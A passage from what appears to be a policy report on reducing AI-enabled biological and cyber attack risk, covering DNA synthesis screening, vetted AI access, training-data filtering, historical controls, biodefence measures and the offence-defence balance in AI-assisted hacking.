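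The estimates are least useful for declaring a given level of residual risk acceptable. A regulator who set the limit at 0.2% a year could not tell whether the actual risk was above or below it. The model is still useful for comparing measures, because each one acts on particular links in the chain. Control of AI acts mainly on L, and even perfect control leaves the baseline of 0.17%. Halving O, E or R for every group would halve that baseline to under 0.09%, including the part that comes from biologists who need no help from AI.

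## How raising the cost floor works

In Righetti's model, most of the risk that would remain under perfect control of AI comes from biologists who don't need AI's help. Reducing that risk means making attacks harder by means other than controlling AI. A measure can raise the cost floor by making an attack require more money, skill or time, or by making the attacker easier to detect.

### Money, skill, time and exposure

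Money is the easiest of the four to measure, but needing more of it hardly affects a rich group. An extra $20,000 would put a project out of reach of many novices but would have mattered little to Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million on its weapons. Groups can also reduce one of the four by accepting more of another. A cult that lacks skill can recruit scientists, but each recruit might talk to the police. Exposure is the hardest to avoid, because extra people, purchases and months all add to it.

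Suppose a plot takes six months and a new control doubles that to a year. By Righetti's rule of thumb, the number of people trying halves each time the required effort doubles, so half would give up. The rest would have to stay hidden for twice as long. If the police had a 3% chance of discovering a plot in any month, a figure invented for this example, 83% of plots would survive six months undetected (0.97^6) and 69% would survive a year (0.97^12). Together, the two effects would cut the number of completed plots to about 42% of what it was, even though the attack would still be possible.

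The benefit of raising the cost floor depends on how many would-be attackers can only just meet it. A slight increase does nothing if everyone who wants to attack can still easily meet the higher floor, or if nobody could meet the old one.

### Vetted access to AI

Checks on AI users raise the skill an attacker needs, because people who fail the checks must learn from weaker sources. They also make attackers easier to identify, because people who pass leave a name and a record. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) covers Anthropic's September threat report, which recommended checks on users and concluded that the company must keep enough data to spot misuse later.

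Developers already withhold some abilities. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company does not offer the public protein design in its most capable model. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that month, told Owens that data should be handled the same way, with tiers of access that let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Such vetting protects the public only until an open-weight model offers the same help.

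### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists buy custom-made strands of DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens orders checks whether the sequence matches those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes synthesis as a critical point of control because it turns a design on a computer into physical material. Screening applies to a trained biologist as much as to a novice with a chatbot, so it can reduce some of the risk that controls on AI don't address.

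*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Private firms started the practice themselves, developing screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework.

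The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory and must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

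Congress is considering wider laws. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article, describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every gene synthesis company selling to American customers to screen orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter calling for such a law, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. They give up little by supporting it, because the duty would fall on another industry. Leading American DNA makers also signed, and their support is more significant because the law would apply to them, although firms that already screen would gain if their competitors had to.

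European law does not yet require screening. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide requirement in its Biotech Act of December 2025, and health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out voluntary good practice for everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in Britain. By August 2026, British ministers were considering whether to require screening by law (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

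RAND's study is the first attempt to estimate the cost of these choices for the EU. It compared three policies with current practice over ten years.

| Policy | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary code of conduct | €193 million |
| Condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Legal duty for all suppliers | €4.6 billion |

The legal duty does best partly because deterrence rises faster than coverage as coverage becomes nearly complete. RAND estimates €6 in benefits for every €1 spent, which implies yearly costs of about €0.9 billion and benefits of about €5.5 billion. The costs are fairly easy to check, and RAND thinks it has overestimated them. The benefits depend on how often accidents and attacks would otherwise happen, and published estimates of that differ by far more than a factor of six. The ranking of the three policies is therefore more believable than the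 sums. The research was partly funded by a gift from Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds and promotes DNA screening.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppliers and governments should also disclose little enough that a criminal can't tell how a given supplier will respond. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a supplier chosen at random would flag a dangerous order 72% of the time. Someone who tried twice would have a 92% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.28^2). Trying again helps against a purely technical obstacle, but it is dangerous when each failure can bring a visit from the FBI.

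### Controls on materials and research

Nuclear weapons have the highest cost floor, and controls on nuclear material protect it. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have produced, so governments can concentrate on guarding or removing existing stocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's Nuclear Security Index counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of such material in 2012 and 22 in 2020. No small group or lone attacker has built a nuclear weapon, but that was also true before 2012, so we can't tell how much the removals contributed.

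Ingredients for explosives are much harder to control because farms, factories and households use them. EU rules in force since 2021 bar the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations without a licence, and require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These rules raise an attacker's risk of being detected more than they raise the attacker's expenses.

In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as writing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for assessing and reporting risks. Stopping an experiment can prevent both the creation of a dangerous organism and the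 discovery of how to make it. Monrad and colleagues plan to extend safeguards to companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

### Removing hazardous material from training

A developer can also leave dangerous subjects out of a model's training text. This is one of the few safeguards that still work after someone downloads or steals the weights. The most prominent test of it so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

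The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of Moonshot's gain since the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 points). Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove, so a model that programs better will usually hack better too.

Filtering probably works better for biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is a small, specialised part of the literature. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about these threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject, at least ten times as much as models with other safeguards. These models were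 far smaller than the best open ones, and the tests measured knowledge rather than laboratory success. Developers of open-weight models could still reasonably filter biology first, since they can't add a safeguard after release.

### What older controls achieved

No one can measure how well DNA screening prevents epidemics, because there have been no known attacks of that kind. Better evidence comes from controls on things that people misuse often.

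After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns from general ownership and bought back about 650,000 guns. *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (Chapman, Alpers and Jones, 2016) compared deaths before and after the reform. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five dead victims from 1979 to 1996 and none from 1997 to May 2016. Excluding Port Arthur, which prompted the law, the chance that the other 12 would all fall in the first 18 of the 37 years is about one in 5,700 ((18/37)^12) if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Gun deaths also fell faster after the reform, but so did killings and suicides by other means, so the study could not attribute the fall to the law. Mass killings continued by other methods, including an arson attack on a hostel that killed 15 people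 in 2000. The law made mass shootings much rarer but did not prevent them all. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah gathering on Bondi Beach.

The EESC (2026), a committee of employers, unions and other groups that advises EU lawmakers, recommends treating dangerous biological products like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and licensing the people who may receive them. That makes past drug controls a useful precedent. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects of a 1995 crackdown by American authorities on the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved. But the price was back to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18. Strong demand in a large market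 gives suppliers good reason to adapt. Terrorists have no such market, so a similar control might work for longer against them, but the study shows that early success may not persist.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for displacement among terrorists. They analysed quarterly counts of different kinds of attack from 1968 to 1988, a period that includes the introduction of metal detectors at airports in 1973. Hijackings fell sharply after the detectors were introduced, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased, so terrorists who wanted hostages evidently switched to other ways of taking them.

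People who lose access to one method do not always switch to another. *The British Gas Suicide Story* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) examines the replacement of poisonous household gas in England and Wales. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 a year, while they rose in most other European countries. Few people seem to have turned to another method. This proves little about terrorist plots, because someone in a personal crisis is very different from a terrorist with a plan.

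Displacement can also be acceptable, depending on what the attacker switches to. Driving a plotter from poison to a bomb may lead to more deaths, as Binder warned. But if a weapon that could start an epidemic had a 1% chance of killing a million people, its expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. The same attacker with a gun might have a 50% chance of killing 20 people, an expected toll of 10. Raising the floor is therefore most valuable for the few weapons that could kill thousands, even if every thwarted attacker switched to something simpler.

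### The determined attacker

In 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, concluded that security measures could not keep a determined adversary from obtaining dangerous biological materials. If so, a higher cost floor might inconvenience scientists and amateurs without affecting the most dangerous attackers.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who promises that controls will stop every attack, but it treats determination as something a person either has or lacks. By Righetti's estimates, most people who start on a biological attack would give up within six months. Controls can make an attack take more work than such people are willing to do. Even al-Qaeda's leaders, committed as they were, hesitated over the complexity of the September 11 plan.

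Delaying attackers who never give up helps only if something else stops them in the meantime, such as the police finding the plot or the group falling apart. The authorities neglected Aum Shinrikyo for years, which gave it time to recover from its setbacks.

The effects of partial barriers also multiply. If three independent barriers each stop half of the people who reach them, only one in eight gets past all three. The protection is weaker when the same people can pass every barrier. Suppose that 90 of 100 would-be attackers are amateurs, and each barrier stops half of the amateurs who reach it. The other ten are trained insiders, whom no barrier stops. About 11 amateurs and all ten insiders would get through. The barriers would stop almost four-fifths of the attackers, but nearly half of those remaining would be insiders like Bruce Ivins. More barriers of the same kind would do little to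 stop insiders, and vetting of laboratory staff and attention from colleagues would do more.

RAND's August report draws a similar distinction. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that Guerra's team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state, which governments have to deter. Ideological groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. The report covers only events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, so it is weaker evidence about smaller attacks. Still, its distinction suggests that the Defense Science Board's objection applies mainly to states and insiders, and much less to the novices whom AI might bring within reach of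 such weapons.

### Erosion

Technological progress lowers the cost floor each year, so a control that works now will lose some of its value. If the floor falls by a factor of g each year, a control that doubles it will keep it above its original level for ln(2)/ln(g) years. That is about three years if the floor falls 20% a year (g = 1.25), and one year if it halves every year.

Slow rule-making uses up much of that time. The new US DNA policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the executive order of May 2025. A cost floor falling by 20% a year would drop by about 40% over those 29 months. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's staff want Congress to require one every two.

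AI mainly reduces the skill an attack requires. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points to trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for obtaining biological weapons when they used a frontier model, and reports large changes between model generations within months. Those trials measured plans, and in the Active Site trial, better advice did not lead to more success in the laboratory. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. The experts thought its main effect was to lower the barrier for less skilled people and states.

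Equipment gets cheaper more slowly than advice, and the risk of getting caught may not fall, since the police and suppliers can also use better software. It therefore seems sensible to put more effort into controls on materials and into detection as AI improves, because they raise the costs that a chatbot reduces least. Both will need constant updating. Monrad and colleagues say that technical advances in the past six months have already forced them to change their plans for DNA screening. They accept that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give priority to other measures. That is an unusual admission from a funder that has championed screening, and it makes their optimism about the next few years easier to believe.

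### The burden on legitimate researchers

Nearly everyone these controls affect is innocent. RAND's European model assumes that a supplier spends €100 to resolve each flagged order, although some companies now report spending $20 on a customer check. The model also counts "research loss", the value of legitimate work that scientists delay, change, abandon or move abroad. Synthetic DNA is a small part of research budgets, and RAND found that a legal duty would do more harm than good only if far more work were lost than it expects. The estimate leaves out slower effects on innovation, which are the hardest to measure and could be the largest.

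False alarms are expensive when dangerous customers are very rare. In Righetti's model, about 0.3 in every million biologists try to start an epidemic each year. If a screener wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers once a year, it would flag about 33,000 of them for each dangerous one, at a cost of €3.3 million. Each biologist who tries has about a 2.7% chance of causing an epidemic, so preventing one epidemic this way would cost roughly €120 million, even if the screener caught every dangerous customer. That is a good price for avoiding more than 10,000 deaths, but it would be a much worse one if attempts were a hundred times rarer.

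Restrictions on AI can also hinder legitimate scientists, which is a less visible drawback. Claude's protein designs show that drug researchers can want the same ability that is worth withholding from terrorists. A scientist at a small company or a poor university may find it harder to pass a check than one at a famous institute. Guerra acknowledges that biology has been open because its purpose is discovery and saving lives. Scientists who lose a useful tool may also turn to an open-weight model, whose use nobody monitors.

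Sharing information could reduce false alarms. ScholarPeer reports that RAND wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool warning signs, because a pattern may be visible only to someone who sees them all. If an AI company and a DNA supplier each wrongly flagged 1% of the same million honest customers, and their mistakes were unrelated, each would flag 10,000 people but only 100 would be flagged by both. Investigators could look closely at 100 people, but not at 10,000. However, they would miss anyone flagged by only one company, and honest scientists would have to accept that their chatbot questions and laboratory purchases might end up in the same file.

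## How far defensive investment reduces harm

Screening, vetting and police work will miss some attackers. The harm those attackers do depends on how quickly others notice the attack, how well people can protect themselves and how soon they can repair the damage.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by the stage at which they interrupt harm from AI. It describes five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Rules for AI developers act on the first two stages. The paper calls measures that act on the later stages adaptation, and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy. The table shows some of its examples for a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure, with equivalents for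 a deliberate epidemic.

| Type | What it reduces | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Number of attempts | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Finding and fixing software flaws | Early detection, cleaner indoor air |
| Remedy | Harm from a successful attempt | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Vaccines, protective equipment for essential workers |

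Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. Cutting each factor by 30% would leave 34% of the harm (0.7^3). Reducing the number of attempts overlaps with raising the cost floor, so defensive investment here mostly means reducing the chance of success and the harm from a success.

Defence and remedy work whoever the attacker is because they do not depend on limiting the attacker's capability. Good ventilation removes a virus from a room whether it came from a terrorist with a stolen model, a biologist who needed no AI, a laboratory accident or an animal. In Righetti's model, it would lower both the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. This applies to attacks by novices and by the trained biologists whom controls on AI hardly affect.

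Bernardi and colleagues also expect controls on AI to weaken as training gets cheaper. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that investigators struggle to trace an attack back to an open-weight model. Defences against the attack itself still work when controls weaken or tracing fails.

Preparedness may also discourage attackers. Owens reports that RAND's August study of AI and biological weapons treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. This should work on groups that want to coerce a government, because a threat loses force if the target can contain the outbreak. It is less likely to work on people who simply want mass death, though even they might abandon a weapon they expected to fail.

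Bernardi and colleagues offer their scheme as an aid to thinking and do not claim that any particular measure works. Evidence that a measure works has to come from the field it belongs to.

### Fast vaccines and early warning

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks governments have been wrong to rely mainly on vaccines and drugs to stop epidemics. His paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that countries should delay the spread of dangerous biological knowledge and materials while they build systems to detect outbreaks and prevent infection. Esvelt co-founded SecureBio, which describes the paper as its founding framework, so he has a stake in the programme he recommends.

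He objects to relying on vaccines because they arrive too late. Scientists can design one within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take months. The United States and the G7 have set a goal of 100 days. Yet 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, it had infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. A vaccine also isn't guaranteed, since decades of work have not produced one for HIV.

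Vaccines can save many lives even when they arrive months into a pandemic. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. The first vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimated that authorisation after 100 days would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the start of 2022, or about 37,000 for each day sooner. Both estimates come from models of one virus, which killed a small share of those it infected, so they are weak evidence of how many lives vaccines would save against a deadlier one.

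Early warning matters because epidemics grow by doubling. If infections double every week, they multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days (2^(100/7)) unless something slows them. Starting two weeks sooner would mean a quarter as many infections on each day of the response.

Esvelt proposes daily sequencing of the genetic material in wastewater from major airports and arriving flights. Most monitoring targets known pathogens, which takes less sequencing but can miss a new one. Untargeted sequencing covers all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can look for anything that is growing exponentially. Esvelt estimated that monitoring air travellers would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that a system covering all spreading biological threats, including those in the environment, would cost a couple of billion. Righetti values preventing a death at about $8.3 million,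 so the benefits of a system costing $2 billion a year would match its cost if it prevented about 240 deaths a year.

Airport monitoring has already provided some early warnings. *Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance* (Wegrzyn et al., 2023) describes an American programme that tested volunteers arriving at four airports. It found one omicron subvariant a week before anyone reported it elsewhere in the country, and another 43 days before. But the programme was looking for a known virus, and recognising an unfamiliar pathogen in sewage is harder. SecureBio has since published studies comparing sampling methods and testing whether indoor air is a useful source.

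Governments have both increased and cut funding for biological defence since Esvelt wrote. In June 2025 Britain announced £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Two months later the US health department said it would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the quickest to design, so the decision weakened the part of the American defence that depends most on speed.

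### How much transmission has to fall

Measures that prevent infection can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number would otherwise be R, transmission has to fall by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/R.

| Disease | Rough value of R without precautions | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 50% |
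| Early COVID-19 | 3 | 67% |
| Measles | 15 | 93% |

Several measures can achieve the reduction together. If cleaner air cut transmission by 40%, masks by 20% and isolating the sick by 30%, then 34% of transmission would remain (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). That would roughly halt the growth of early COVID-19, but each person with a disease like measles would still infect about five others.

Masks do less in practice than in a laboratory because many people don't wear them properly, or at all. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. In villages that received surgical masks, the fall was 35% among people over 60. These modest gains came from a cheap programme that changed the behaviour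 of fewer than a third of people, so they are a poor guide to what good equipment could do for people who feared for their lives.

Esvelt wants the workers who keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going to have comfortable respirators with a battery-powered pump that supplies filtered air. He calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and that a good respirator in perfect condition would cut that to between one and six. That exposure could still cause infection, so he suggests adding germicidal lights inside the device.

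Essential workers make up about 10% of Americans on Esvelt's narrow definition and 16.5% on a wider one. He estimates that stockpiling equipment for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. The total for the United States would be up to about $15 billion if he means per worker, or about $100 billion if he means per resident. The larger figure is roughly the value of preventing 12,000 deaths by Righetti's method. Both totals are forecasts, because as of 2022 nobody had made equipment that met Esvelt's standard at a reasonable cost. A stockpile also helps only if workers trust the equipment enough to go to work during a deadly epidemic.

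### Cleaning the air

Ventilation requires no effort from the people it protects. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno et al., 2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms. Students in the 316 classrooms with mechanical ventilation had at least a 74% lower risk of infection than those in rooms that relied on windows. Schools with ventilation systems may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. Aircraft cabins change their air more than 20 times an hour, but Esvelt notes that matching that rate in ordinary buildings would be expensive and often noisy.

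Esvelt has higher hopes for ultraviolet light with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres, which damages viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin and eyes. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) found that these lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98%. Esvelt estimates that lamps meeting the strictest international exposure limit at the time would remove about 80% of floating pathogens in five minutes, but almost none of the droplets that pass between two people in conversation.

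Germicidal lamps may work much less well in everyday life than in a test chamber. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) reports a trial of the lamps in four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9% less frequent with the lamps, a difference that could be due to chance. Lamps in one part of a building can't stop infections that people catch elsewhere, and a small trial can easily miss a moderate effect. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a 98% reduction in airborne bacteria would reduce disease by a similar amount.

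Esvelt argues that employers would eventually install lamps to save money, since infectious disease cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or around $2,000 per worker. But at 2022 prices, lighting 100 square metres cost $10,000–20,000 a year. If ten people worked there, that would be $1,000–2,000 each, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of the losses to break even. He expects light-emitting diodes to bring the price down, but they would first need to become at least 50 times as efficient.

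### AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026

Cyber defence is a test case for what happens once a dangerous capability has spread. On 24 November 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers used software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Restrictions on frontier models could have done little to prevent the use of open models.

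The attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the officials found none of the weaknesses new. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that these attacks are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

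The finding is encouraging, but it covers only incidents that came to the agency's attention, so it would miss a careful attacker who went unnoticed. The officials gave no count. Good practice is also demanding, since it requires prompt updates, strong authentication and a complete list of every system connected to the internet, and many organisations have none of these.

The rise was also so recent that officials were unsure of it for some time. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The attacks that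 the agency later described therefore seem to have begun before the trend was clear, which is a reason to invest in defence before the evidence is complete.

Models have also kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models recently solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December the NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

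### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and developers can give them the best ones first. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Bernardi and colleagues had suggested this approach two years earlier. Defenders with a stronger model can find and fix flaws before attackers' models are good enough to find them.

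The programme's benefit is hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear. Defenders most need help with discovery, though skill at exploitation also helps them tell which of a thousand minor-looking flaws are dangerous and should be fixed first. Sharing a model with many defenders also creates more opportunities for unauthorised access, as happened with Mythos Preview.

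The emergency in October 2026 over PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, shows how a successful defence can go. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that researchers found two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

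The defenders had the advantage in this case because they found the flaws first and the whole industry was paying attention, but neither will always be true. Major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Few organisations can treat every flaw as an emergency. Johnson mentions that rushing to install fixes also appears to have caused some outages, so administrators may have good reason to hesitate.

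### Organisations that fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls organisations with old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge". Such organisations are common. In a British government survey it cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

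Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble for companies, because there were too few skilled attackers to target all the vulnerable ones. If an attack on a small firm takes $2,000 of skilled labour and has a 2% chance of yielding $50,000, the expected return of $1,000 doesn't cover the labour, so a criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same firm becomes a profitable target with no change in its security. Terrorists don't need a profit, but their budgets are limited too, so cheaper attacks let them try more often.

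AI also shortens the time available to respond. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 that found turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. A company that installed fixes within two weeks would usually have been safe. If attackers need one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days. GLM 5.3's ability to build attacks from Firefox's published fixes suggests that one day is already realistic for some software.

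Leaving a few known flaws unpatched can lead to many incidents. CPO Magazine reports that three known flaws led to 29 of the incidents the NCSC handled in one year. According to figures from the telecoms company Verizon, cited in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, attackers now get in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier.

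AI can help these organisations only if someone deploys it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will gain more than defenders in the short term. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can run an AI agent on a network without caring what it breaks, but a hospital has to keep its systems working, and its security team may need permission from several departments before changing anything.

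Outside help may also be scarce when many organisations want it at once. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some firms can't take on new customers because attacks have risen, although others in the industry disagree that this is a general problem.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) concluded that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours attackers at low levels of investment and defenders once investment is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

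In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and defenders have not, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × x × (1 − x).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
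| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers gain as both improve. Once each side finds more than half, defenders have already fixed most of what attackers discover. But a single flaw may be enough for an attack, so defenders become reasonably safe only when they find almost all of them. The period before that could be dangerous even if defence wins in the end. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, has compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the undergrowth that makes such fires dangerous.

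The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Software keeps changing, and every new feature can bring new flaws. The model also assumes that defenders install a fix as soon as they find a flaw, which trailing-edge organisations do not. This is Murphy and Stone's main objection to applying the theory to ordinary companies, since a defender who invests nothing loses regardless of what the theory predicts for equal investment.

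The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently may be too pessimistic, because similar AI models tend to find the same flaws. If the defender's model finds every flaw that the attacker's model can find, the attacker has none left to use once those flaws are fixed, even if both models miss half of the total. Open models trail the frontier in hacking by six or seven months. That could be enough time to protect well-run software if its developers scan it thoroughly and its users install the fixes before the open models catch up.

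The theory fits biology less well. Nobody can fix a human body as quickly as they can fix a computer, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another. Cleaner air and respirators come closest to fixing every flaw at once, because they work against almost any airborne pathogen.

### Weak defences and too many targets

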